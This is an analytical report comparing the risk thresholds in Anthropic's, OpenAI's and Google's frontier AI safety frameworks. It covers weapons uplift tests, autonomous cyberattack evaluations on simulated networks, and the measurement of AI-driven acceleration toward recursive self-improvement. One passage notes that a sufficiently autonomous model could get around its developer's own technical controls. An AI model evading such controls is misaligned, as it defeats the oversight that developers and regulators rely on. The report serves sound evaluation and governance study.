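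| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Below Google's CBRN CCL |

In early decisions, Anthropic and OpenAI applied stronger safeguards while uncertain whether their models had reached the thresholds. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 protections* (2025) describes the safeguards for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. Under its policy at the time, the company had committed to treating a model as past a threshold unless it could show that the model was sufficiently far below it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, the system card for a version of ChatGPT that can operate a browser and other software, reports that the company applied its High safeguards without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

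Anthropic's verdicts have since become firmer. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the company's thresholds, says Claude Mythos Preview had likely crossed CB-1 because it could give specific, actionable information that saved even experts a lot of time. By Mythos 5.1, Anthropic no longer hedged the CB-1 verdict. OpenAI still described Astra's High designation as precautionary more than a year after it first applied the label to ChatGPT agent.

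The table does not show whether GPT-5 was more dangerous than Gemini 3 Pro. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the higher label because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold, while Google judged its model against a different actor and a different measure of harm. Either model could be the more capable one, or they could be equally capable.

Google assessed Gemini 3 Pro before the TCL existed, so the October 2026 safety report on Gemini 4 Argon is a better guide to Google's current models. Anthropic's conclusion about Mythos 5.1 does not automatically apply to Mythos 5.2.

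### What Astra's scores measure

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how a company turns a threshold in its framework into tests. OpenAI assumes that one of the main obstacles for novices is a lack of practical laboratory skill, especially knowledge usually learned by doing the work. It therefore gives the model four sets of questions about laboratory problems and compares its scores with those of human experts. It also considers outside testing and earlier laboratory studies.

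| Test for High | OpenAI's marker | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Problems in published protocols | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Hands-on knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Problems in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

Astra exceeded the marker on two tests outright and on a third after OpenAI adjusted for refusals. OpenAI trains the model to decline some dangerous questions, so it counts each refusal as a success to avoid underestimating what the model knows. On the 60-question hands-on knowledge test, the adjustment added the equivalent of 16 correct answers and moved Astra from well below the marker to well above it. The adjusted score of 90 percent is a sensible upper bound on the model's ability, but a reader who saw only that figure could mistake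 it for a measured score.

OpenAI defined the High threshold by how much a model helps a novice beyond what the tools of 2021 could, but none of the four tests includes a novice or a comparison with those tools. They measure whether the model answers as well as an expert, and a novice may still not know which questions to ask or how to act on the answers.

The expert markers are also imprecise, even though they are reported with decimals. For the unpublished protocols, OpenAI used the 80th percentile of only 12 experts' scores, so a few people determined the marker. OpenAI thinks that this test and the hands-on knowledge test may be saturated, and so no longer distinguish well between strong models. It is considering retiring both. It also says that further laboratory studies with people could change its conclusion that Astra should count as High.

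OpenAI used four other tests for the Critical threshold, all on biological prediction and design. It also ran them on a version of the model trained not to refuse, so it had less need to guess why the model refused a task. Astra reached none of the markers. Its closest result was 0.528 against a marker of 0.600, nearly the same as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.529. OpenAI calls the markers preliminary, and it based those for the three newest tests partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

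All four tests concern the novel-threat part of the Critical threshold. None measures whether the model can complete laboratory work through connected equipment, the other way to reach Critical. The results are therefore better evidence that Astra would not enable an expert to design a new threat than that it could not automate production of a known one.

OpenAI prioritizes biological tests over chemical ones because biological threats can do more damage, and it uses the results as indicators for the whole biological and chemical category. A "not Critical" verdict therefore applies to both fields but is based mostly on biological tests. A model with unusual ability in chemistry and ordinary ability in biology could score below the indicator levels.

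### The uplift trials

A trial with people comes closer to what the thresholds describe. Some participants work on a task with a model and others without it, and the researchers divide the first group's average score by the second's. Anthropic published ratios of 1.82 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 for Claude Opus 4.5, both below a marker of 2.

The trials were small, and Anthropic gave no confidence intervals for the ratios, so readers cannot tell whether 1.97 is reliably below 2 or whether Opus 4.5 helped more than Opus 4. If participants without a model averaged 30 points out of 100, the marker would be 60 points, and a ratio of 1.97 would correspond to 59.1. In a small group, one participant doing better could raise the average by that difference.

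A ratio also doesn't show how well people did. An increase from 5 points to 10 and an increase from 40 to 80 both give a ratio of 2, though only the second group has come close to mastering the task. If the comparison group scores more than 50 out of a maximum of 100, no model can reach the marker of 2. A company that reports such a ratio should therefore publish both groups' scores, the number of participants and the ratio's uncertainty interval.

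The choice of comparison group matters as much as its size. A trial that followed the wording of CB-2 would limit the comparison group to AI models available in 2023 and test whether a well-resourced team still needed a leading specialist. For OpenAI's High threshold, the comparison group would be novices with tools available in 2021. The same ratio of 1.97 would therefore mean something different in each trial. Anterola and colleagues also found the public evidence on biological risk too limited to set a common numerical minimum.

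## Comparing the cyberattack thresholds

For cyberattacks, OpenAI has two thresholds, Google has one and Anthropic has none. OpenAI's first Critical rating for a model was in cybersecurity, so readers can check the wording of the thresholds against test results.

### What the thresholds describe

| Part | OpenAI: High | OpenAI: Critical | Google: cyber CCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Preparedness Framework, Version 2, April 15, 2025 | Preparedness Framework, Version 2, April 15, 2025 | Frontier Safety Framework, wording of version 3.0, September 2025 |
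| Harm | More attacks of existing kinds | Catastrophe, for example from hacked military or industrial systems | High-impact attacks that add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Actor | None | Someone who sets a goal, or nobody | People who misuse the model |
| Size of help | Removes bottlenecks to scaling attacks | The model does the work itself | "Sufficient uplift" |
| Baseline | None | None | No generative AI |
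| Tools | None | Allowed | None |
| Safeguards | None | None | Google judges the model without added safeguards |
| Type | Capability | Capability | Outcome |

A model can meet each of OpenAI's thresholds in two ways. It reaches High if it automates either whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and exploitation of software flaws that matter in real attacks. It reaches Critical if it can find zero-days (flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about) and build working exploits for them without human help, at every level of severity and in many hardened critical systems. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

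OpenAI's High threshold covers abilities that significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, while its Critical threshold covers abilities that open new routes with "no ready precedent". OpenAI does not define how many systems count as "many" or how well protected a "reasonably hardened" target must be. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the High threshold vague and the Critical one extremely high, and warns that AI could greatly strengthen human hackers before it automates their work. The High threshold may already cover that case. OpenAI writes that a model can remove bottlenecks "including by" automating attacks, which suggests that automation is only one example, though the text can also be read as requiring it.

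OpenAI uses a baseline to decide which risk areas to track, including cybersecurity. It tracks an area only if existing tools, such as those of 2021, could not produce the same harm in the same way. Neither of its cyber thresholds includes a baseline, so the 2021 comparison has no stated role in judging whether a particular model reaches them.

OpenAI's High threshold and Google's threshold describe the most similar harms. At High, OpenAI worries that a larger volume of ordinary attacks could upset the balance between attackers and defenders. A large enough increase would also cause the severe additional harm described in Google's threshold. Anterola and colleagues think this overlap is enough to make a common minimum threshold practical.

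OpenAI and Google could still classify the same model differently, because OpenAI's High threshold concerns capability and Google's concerns expected harm. For example, a model that carries out no attacks itself but coaches thousands of unskilled criminals through ordinary computer break-ins could reach Google's threshold. Whether it reached High would depend on how OpenAI interprets "including by" in its definition of that threshold.

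They also differ in how they treat attacks a model carries out without a malicious user. OpenAI's explanation of High includes the danger that a model with enough autonomy could get around the company's own technical controls. Google lists its cyber threshold under misuse, which it defines as the risk of "threat actors" using a model to cause harm. An incident like the Hugging Face break-in would therefore fit Google's misalignment thresholds better than its cyber threshold.

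### How Anthropic came to have no cyber threshold

In version 2.2 of its RSP, Anthropic described cyber abilities that included developing complex malware and finding new chains of zero-day exploits, but it left open both the exact threshold and the necessary safeguards. Anterola and colleagues point out that the company dropped the category in version 3.0 without resolving either question.

The deletion hardly changed what Anthropic had to do, because version 2.2 had no cyber threshold to enforce. But it removed a public acknowledgment that the work was unfinished. A regulator could have cited version 2.2 and asked when Anthropic would set the missing threshold. The current policy contains no such promise. Anthropic continues to evaluate its models' cyber abilities, but the RSP does not require it to add safeguards, whatever the results.

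The omission became important on April 7, six weeks after version 3.0 took effect, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model for cybersecurity at the time.

### Two models on the same test in spring 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, built The Last Ones (TLO), a simulated attack on a company network with 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April, estimated that people would need 20 hours to finish it. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps.

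A month later, the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview.

| Model | Reported | Complete takeovers | Average steps completed | Cyber designation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | None | 16 of 32 | No threshold |
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 22 of 32 | No threshold |
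| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | Not given | No threshold |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | Not given | High |

Mythos Preview achieved more complete takeovers than GPT-5.5, but only GPT-5.5 received a cyber designation, which was High. Mythos Preview had none because Anthropic had no cyberattack threshold for it to cross, so the difference does not mean that it passed a safety test that GPT-5.5 failed.

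Ten attempts per model on TLO are too few to show that Mythos Preview was the better attacker. If both models had the same underlying success rate of 45 percent, their totals would still differ by three or more takeovers about a quarter of the time. Other results do favor the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint, which was the first model to complete the institute's second simulated attack, Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, explains that people disagreed about the two models partly because they were discussing different versions of Mythos Preview. An early version was very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability, and a much stronger one followed in April.

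TLO does not establish whether either model meets the High threshold. Its network is small and weakly defended, and the model starts with access to it. No defenders respond, and the model faces no penalty for setting off alarms. OpenAI's threshold requires "reasonably hardened targets", so even ten takeovers out of ten would not show that a model meets that part of it. A model could also meet High by finding and exploiting software flaws, and the institute observed Mythos Preview doing this without human help. Mythos Preview also solved 73 percent of the institute's expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. It would probably have counted as High under OpenAI's framework.

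OpenAI had expected its models to reach this level. In August 2025, GPT-5 scored 27 percent on one set of hacking exercises, and in November GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 percent, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI then began to plan as though each new model could reach High. In February 2026, it first deployed a model that it treated as High for cybersecurity, and it reports strengthening the safeguards with each launch since.

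### What a company gives up by having no threshold

Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to a few major technology companies, through a program called Project Glasswing, as IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes. General users had no access to a model of that class until June, when they received only Claude Fable 5, which blocks high-risk cyber tasks. Withholding a model from the public for two months is a stricter safeguard than many thresholds require.

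Without a threshold, however, outsiders could not tell in advance what would lead Anthropic to restrict a model or lift the restriction. If its next model were just as capable and a competitor had already released something similar, Anthropic could offer it to everyone without breaking any cyber commitment in the RSP. It would not have to explain why it had treated the two models differently.

Because Anthropic has no cyber threshold, outsiders also have no rating to dispute. When OpenAI rates a model High, critics can compare the published evidence with the published wording and argue that the rating should be higher or lower. They can debate whether Anthropic was wise to restrict Mythos Preview, but they can't check that decision against a threshold. They can also infer little from the restriction about how dangerous Anthropic thought the model was, since a company might limit access to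 a worrying model and an extremely dangerous one in the same way.

Restricting a model to a short list of customers does not limit what the developer's own staff or automated systems do with it. OpenAI's Critical threshold, by contrast, already applies during development.

A threshold does not guarantee safety, because a company can interpret it generously or rewrite it. A developer without one may still act cautiously, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview in April. But an official who has to plan for the next model needs to know in advance what the developer will do, and that precedent does not commit Anthropic to acting the same way again.

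### The evidence for rating Astra Critical

OpenAI had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, High for cybersecurity. It rated Astra Critical on September 1 and released it two days later as GPT-6 Astra, with added safeguards and tighter limits on advanced cyber work.

OpenAI based the designation on automated tests and expert-led assessments. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit publicly known flaws. Because Astra might have seen those flaws during training, OpenAI built a second version with 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two zero-days. In the expert-led assessments, it fully compromised a hardened browser and took complete control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account. OpenAI ran the tests on the newer flaws with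 the permissions it gives approved security users, so those results do not show what an ordinary customer could do.

These results are strong evidence that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected software. They are weaker evidence that it meets the rest of the zero-day wording, which requires exploits "of all severity levels" in "many" hardened critical systems. The published account describes one browser and one operating system, though OpenAI may have tested more. OpenAI's announcement summarizes the threshold as finding and exploiting unknown flaws across "many well-protected systems". It omits severity levels and critical systems, which makes the threshold seem easier to meet than it is. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release, uses nearly the same summary.

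An outside evaluation was more cautious. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for offensive cyber ability, worked with OpenAI on the assessment. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Irregular's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Real systems, easy | 14% | 63% |
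| Real systems, medium | 15% | 30% |
| Real systems, hard | 17% | 39% |
| Real systems, elite | 0% | 0% |
| Long attack scenarios | 27% | 59% |
| Evading detection | 51% | 52% |

Irregular sorted the challenges by predicted difficulty, but Astra did better on the hard ones than on the medium ones. The scores of zero in the elite category are the most relevant to the Critical threshold. Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets".

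That conclusion is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's report of a compromised hardened browser, though the two companies may have tested different things. Irregular also found a zero-day in a common browser's JavaScript engine, but it had turned off the protective layer that normally contains such an attack, whereas OpenAI's experts report that Astra broke out of that layer. "Fully hardened" may also be a higher standard than the "hardened" in OpenAI's threshold. Neither company defines its term, so the public evidence from September is stronger for treating Astra as Critical than for concluding that it met every part of the zero-day wording.

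### The December result on a harder network

Stronger outside evidence came on December 1, when the AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is the institute's hardest simulated network so far, with stronger security controls than TLO. The institute deliberately left a way to break into TLO but didn't leave one in Zero Energy, so a model had to find its own.

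| Model | OpenAI's cyber rating | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | High | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | Critical | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Critical | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The times and costs come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The five hours in the title are the time of the fastest run, which took about a third of the median time. Comparing them with the five months the institute had spent designing, building and securing the network would be misleading, because building a network and breaking into it are different tasks.

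The results match OpenAI's ratings. The High model failed every attempt and both Critical models succeeded in every run that finished, so the boundary between the two levels appears to reflect a real difference in ability. Three models are a small sample, though, and the institute thinks GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more computation or different instructions.

The institute concluded that its results support the Critical rating. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that they bear mainly on the part of the threshold about new kinds of attack, because the models received only a general goal, worked out a new attack on a hardened network and carried it out. The models also did original security research and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its earlier simulations. OpenAI's September evidence mostly concerned zero-days.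 A model needs to meet only one part of the threshold, so the December result strengthens the case for Critical even if doubts remain about "many" systems and "all severity levels".

A setup error weakens the result somewhat, because it gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute intended. They had no login credentials, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a foothold. OpenAI's wording requires an "end-to-end" attack, which should include getting in. The institute plans to test outside and inside starts separately in the next version.

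No security team was watching the network either, so the test does not show whether the models could avoid detection or keep their access once someone responded. In Irregular's tests, Astra succeeded at about half of the evasion tasks, no better than GPT-5.6 Sol, even though it had improved greatly at finding flaws and carrying out long attacks. A company with alert defenders might therefore be harder to attack than Zero Energy. But the simulated network was also smaller than most corporate ones and had no cloud systems or real users, which left the models fewer ways in.

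The institute also turned off the models' cyber safeguards, which would have hidden part of what the models can do. This makes the test more informative about OpenAI's Critical threshold, which concerns a model's capability, though less so about public use.

### Why Critical has no partner

OpenAI's High threshold and Google's cyber threshold address reasonably similar harms, but they differ considerably in the evidence needed to meet them. A successful test can be enough for a model to reach High, while Google must also judge how much harm would follow.

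Google's framework has no equivalent to Critical because it has only one cyber level. A Gemini model that barely reached that level and one that could break into Zero Energy every time would receive the same classification. Google has not set a Tracked Capability Level for cyber, and such a level would be lower than the existing one.

The companies also measure different things. OpenAI's upper level, Critical, depends on how new an attack is and how independently the model works, while Google's threshold depends on total expected harm. Thousands of familiar ransomware attacks could do more damage than one unprecedented break-in, so a model might far exceed Google's threshold without approaching Critical. Even if Google added a second level for greater harm, it would not correspond to Critical.

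Even without a second level, Google can respond more strongly to a more dangerous model. It writes that it may wait to choose specific safeguards until a model reaches a threshold. This is sensible if nobody can predict which safeguards will work, but outsiders cannot tell from the framework where Google would separate models like GPT-5.5 from models like Astra. OpenAI's two levels make that distinction explicit.

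The newest models from Google and Anthropic therefore have no cyber verdict equivalent to Astra's. Even if Gemini 4 Argon reached Google's cyber threshold, that would not show whether its cyber capabilities were closer to those of GPT-5.5 or Astra. For Claude Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2, no cyber finding by Anthropic, however serious, could count as crossing a threshold under version 3.4 of the RSP.

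Shared tests can fill part of this gap. The AI Security Institute expects to run frontier models from other developers, although Thesis9 notes that no like-for-like comparison on Zero Energy exists yet. If a Claude or Gemini model solved Zero Energy as reliably as GPT-6.2 Astra did, a regulator would have good reason to ask its developer for protections as strong as OpenAI's, however the developer classified the result under its own framework.

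## Comparing the thresholds for AI that automates AI research

The thresholds for automated AI research describe a change inside the company that builds the models, whereas those for weapons and cyberattacks describe an attack. If AI takes over much of the work of improving AI, new abilities, including the weapons and hacking abilities that other thresholds cover, could arrive faster than the company can test for or protect against them. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human help.

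### What the companies wrote

The table uses version 3.4 of Anthropic's RSP (July 8, 2026), version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 15, 2025) and the wording of version 3.0 of Google's framework (September 2025).

| Threshold | What has to happen | Pace | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, by replacement | Models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost | None | None |
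| Anthropic, by acceleration | Progress in overall AI capabilities doubles, plausibly in large part because of automation | 2 times | The expected pace and the fastest extended pace, both without significant help from AI |
| OpenAI: High | Every OpenAI researcher gains the equivalent of a "mid-career research engineer assistant" | None | The same researchers in 2024 |
| OpenAI: Critical, leading indicator | The model is a "superhuman research-scientist agent" | None | None |
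| OpenAI: Critical, lagging indicator | A generation's worth of improvement takes a fifth of the time, for several months | 5 times | 2024 |
| Google: acceleration level | Use of the model has led to AI progress "substantially accelerating" | No number | "Historical rates" |
| Google: automation level | The model can fully automate the work of "any team of researchers at Google focused on ..." | None | None |

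Anthropic introduces its threshold with the concern that fast progress in energy, robotics, weapons development or AI could upset the global balance of power. But both tests for meeting the threshold concern AI research, which Anthropic considers easier to assess. A model that greatly accelerated weapons research but did little for AI research would match the opening description and still not cross the threshold.

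Anthropic's and Google's replacement tests allow different costs. If a company's research staff cost $1 billion a year, models that did the same work for $4 billion would meet Anthropic's test. They would probably not meet Google's, which requires "approximately comparable" costs. Google's phrase "any team" is ambiguous. If it means every team, Google's threshold is close to Anthropic's replacement test. If one team is enough, a model could reach the threshold much earlier by automating the work of a small team with unusually routine tasks.

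OpenAI's High threshold has no close counterpart. It concerns the help each researcher receives, and a company could give all its researchers an excellent assistant without its models improving any faster. OpenAI's Critical threshold, by contrast, depends on pace. Its lagging indicator gives the step from o1 to o3 as an example of a model generation and four weeks as an example of the shortened time, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace.

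The acceleration tests also differ in timing. Anthropic's covers a doubling that the company will "observe or expect", so a forecast can be enough. OpenAI's lagging indicator requires several months of results, and Google's acceleration level requires that the acceleration has already happened. Unlike the others, Anthropic also requires that continuing the trend seem likely to produce even greater acceleration, so a single jump followed by a return to normal would not count.

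### Why doubling productivity does not double progress

Anthropic warns in a footnote that doubling researchers' productivity is not the same as doubling the rate of progress. In its example, computing power triples in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient. This gives a ninefold "effective scaleup", equivalent to training with nine times the computing power and the original algorithms. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years' progress into one, for an 81-fold (9 × 9) scaleup.

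Suppose AI doubles what researchers achieve but the supply of chips grows as before. In the best case, researchers fit two years of algorithmic improvement into one, a ninefold gain instead of a threefold one. Computing power still triples, so the total gain is 27-fold (3 × 9), or a year and a half of normal progress. To reach 81-fold with the same chips, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold, which is three years' worth of improvement in one.

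Even the best case is optimistic, because researchers may spend part of their extra output on ideas that don't work, or wait for the same scarce computers to test them. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) gives an example from Anthropic's August risk report. Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merged into its production systems, which made research significantly faster, but Anthropic did not believe that its research was moving twice as fast.

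### Five times for three months, or double for a year

Anthropic's doubling and OpenAI's fivefold speed-up can look equivalent if one counts only the extra progress they produce:

Extra progress = (speed multiple − 1) × duration

A company that progresses at five times the normal speed for 3 months gains (5 − 1) × 3 = 12 months of extra progress. A company that progresses at double speed for 12 months gains the same amount, (2 − 1) × 12 = 12 months. If the first company returns to normal speed after its 3 months, both finish the year with 24 months of progress, because the first makes 15 months of progress in the first 3 months and 9 in the rest of the year.

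The equality depends on stopping the clock at a different moment for each company.

| Time at that speed | Extra progress at five times speed | Extra progress at double speed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 12 months | 3 months |
| 6 months | 24 months | 6 months |
| 12 months | 48 months | 12 months |

After six months, the faster company has gained four times as much as the slower one. There is no reason in the formula for it to slow down after three months, and recursive self-improvement is dangerous precisely because it might not. Speed also matters for safety work, because a company that reviews its safeguards every three months would face 6 months' worth of new capabilities at each review if progress ran at twice the normal speed, and 15 months' worth at five times.

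The baselines differ too. Suppose a company's models improved by 10 points on some index in 2024. The company then bought many more chips, and for several generations its models improved by 15 points a year without significant help from AI. Five times the 2024 pace is 50 points a year. Anthropic's test requires double the fastest pace that Anthropic has seen over at least three model generations without such help, which would be 30 points a year. Measured from the 15-point baseline, the 50-point pace is only 3.3 times normal, and three months of it yield 7 extra months of progress, instead of the 12 measured from the 2024 baseline.

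Anthropic has changed its baseline. In February, version 3.0 of the RSP referred to compressing two years of progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one. The current test has no fixed years, so the company can raise the baseline if it decides that AI contributed little to a recent period of fast progress. This can be reasonable, because it avoids mistaking the effect of a large chip purchase for automation. But readers can't interpret the factor of 2 unless Anthropic publishes the baseline pace.

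### The proposal for a common floor

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed legislation based on five principles, including "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement" (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Any speed limit needs an agreed way to measure speed, and Anterola and colleagues had suggested one that July. They proposed a common minimum threshold, under which every company would treat AI research as dangerously accelerated if progress ran at five times the trend for three months. Companies could still set stricter thresholds.

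Their method has three steps:

1. Quantify AI progress by turning models' benchmark results into a measure that allows comparisons over time.
2. Fit a baseline trend to earlier models.
3. Check whether new models break that trend.

Suppose models have gained 1 point a month on a combined index. At that rate, they would gain 3 points over the next three months, while the floor would require 15. An auditor could check whether they had gained that much without seeing the company's threat models or estimating how many people a faster pace might harm, which is an advantage over thresholds that rely on words such as "substantially". Anterola and colleagues chose to measure pace because automated research has no single route to harm and could worsen several other risks at once.

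The claim that the floor "already covers the language of all three major companies" is true only in a limited sense. The floor of five times the trend is close to OpenAI's lagging indicator and would presumably count as substantial acceleration at Google. A company that reached it would normally have passed Anthropic's doubling first. But a company could run at three times the trend for two years and gain 48 months of extra progress without reaching the floor, and a regulator who enforced only the floor would have no reason to intervene.

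**Saturated benchmarks.** A model that already scores 95 percent on a test can gain at most 5 points. An index built from such tests would flatten while the models kept improving, and understating progress is the more dangerous error. Adding harder tests helps, but older models have often not taken them, which makes the baseline difficult to extend. By November, METR was reporting this problem in the abilities that matter here. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these abilities are getting harder to measure. Benzinga reports that Anthropic's own task-based tests had begun to saturate by August.

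A company that measures its progress over three months would detect an acceleration late. After three months at five times the trend, it has already made as much progress as it would in 15 months at the usual rate. If testing and analysis take another two months at the same speed, the total is 25 months. The true delay is longer, because the research that improved a model took place before anyone could test the result. A three-month window may also contain only one or two new models, and one unusually good result is weak evidence of a new trend. A longer window would make the statistics more reliable but delay the warning.

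The delay also depends on which models the auditor can test. Anthropic's November pause on general releases, which Eadicicco reported, could flatten a trend based on public models even if the company's internal models kept improving. The floor would therefore work as a warning only if the auditor had results from unreleased models.

A break in the trend can come from more chips, more staff, a lucky idea or AI doing the research, and none of the three steps distinguishes between these causes. The cause matters because only automation creates a feedback loop in which faster research produces AI that is better at research. For some purposes it hardly matters, since safety teams have less time whatever the cause. Anthropic's threshold addresses the cause, but it requires only that automation "plausibly" accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. Anthropic's staff must make that judgment,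 and careful people could disagree.

### METR's attempt to measure the acceleration

METR tried to answer these questions with data from inside Anthropic. METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and interviewed about fifteen employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They also examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

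The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared growth since October 2025 with growth between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from the index | 1.9 times |
| 95 percent confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across different methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
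| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The figures do not show whether Anthropic had reached a doubling. The confidence interval extends well below and well above 2, and the range across methods is wider still. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

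Bot Mutiny gives METR's two explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later improvement, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. Only the first explanation weakens the case for a doubling, so the choice of models in step one of the floor could change the result in step three.

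Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, while other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80 percent of the 0.9 increase, AI adds about 0.7, and the pace without it would be about 1.2 times the earlier one. AI alone would not have doubled progress, but Anthropic's test requires only that the total pace double and that automation account for a substantial part.

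The late-2025 acceleration complicates the same test. If other factors had raised the pace to 1.5 for long enough, Anthropic could count 1.5 as the fastest extended pace without significant AI help. A current pace of 1.9 would then be only about 1.3 times the baseline. If Anthropic instead concluded that AI had already helped significantly in that period, the older, lower baseline would stand. Whether the threshold is met could therefore depend more on what caused the 2025 acceleration than on the newest model's capabilities.

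METR's estimate is also a useful test of the extra-progress formula. A pace of 1.9 for the 12 months since October 2025 gives (1.9 − 1) × 12, or about 11 extra months. That is almost as much as the 12 extra months from a fivefold speed-up lasting three months, yet even the top of METR's range is far below five. A company at a pace of 1.9 would therefore be close to Anthropic's threshold but far from the proposed floor and OpenAI's lagging indicator. Google could reasonably call that pace "substantial", but its wording does not require it to.

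METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration within the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. That extrapolation depends on a starting estimate that is still too imprecise to distinguish a modest acceleration from a threefold one. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, whereas research often involves deciding which questions are worth asking.

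Outsiders cannot check the whole analysis. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic explained that the information could help competitors move faster. This is a plausible safety reason for secrecy, since the risk in question is faster AI progress, but it means the public has to rely on METR's judgment. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

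### What Anthropic announced in the autumn

Anthropic moved from "not met" to "met" in less than three months.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| August | Risk report | Acceleration below a factor of 2; threshold not met |
| October 26 | Original investor filing | Might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred |
| November 2 | First amendment | Might "imminently meet" the threshold; had missed an earlier acceleration until afterward |
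| November 9 | Claude Mythos 5.2 system card | This model had not met the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain |
| November 10 | Second amendment | Threshold met, based on expected future models and the overall rate of progress |

The August finding was already close to the threshold. METR calculated that Anthropic's private figures implied a factor of 1.97, and the measurement is too uncertain for the difference between 1.97 and 2 to matter in practice. METR found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the threshold. It thought the public report understated the acceleration, but most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking that the models had not crossed it, Zinner reports.

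On November 2, Anthropic still said that no current model had crossed the threshold. Ghosts in the Machine's *Anthropic* (2026) notes that the company also left open the possibility of rewriting the policy. Eight days later, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) replaced the warning with a determination and dropped the statement that Anthropic had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so a regulator who watched only the RSP page would have missed the news.

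The *Financial Times* later reported that Anthropic had activated part of the RSP, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish news summary published on November 19. That report was probably based on the November 10 determination. The filing did not describe Anthropic finding a dangerous model or switching on a fixed set of protections, though the looser word "activated" could suggest either. Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold.

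Anthropic had a good reason to act on a forecast instead of waiting for proof. Benchmark trends show an acceleration only after the research behind it has happened, which is too late for a warning, and the company admitted it had missed an earlier acceleration. But its forecast is hard to check because the filing did not specify which future models Anthropic had in mind, how much faster it expected progress to become, or when. Anthropic's redactions also kept METR from discussing some of the evidence, including forecasts for future models.

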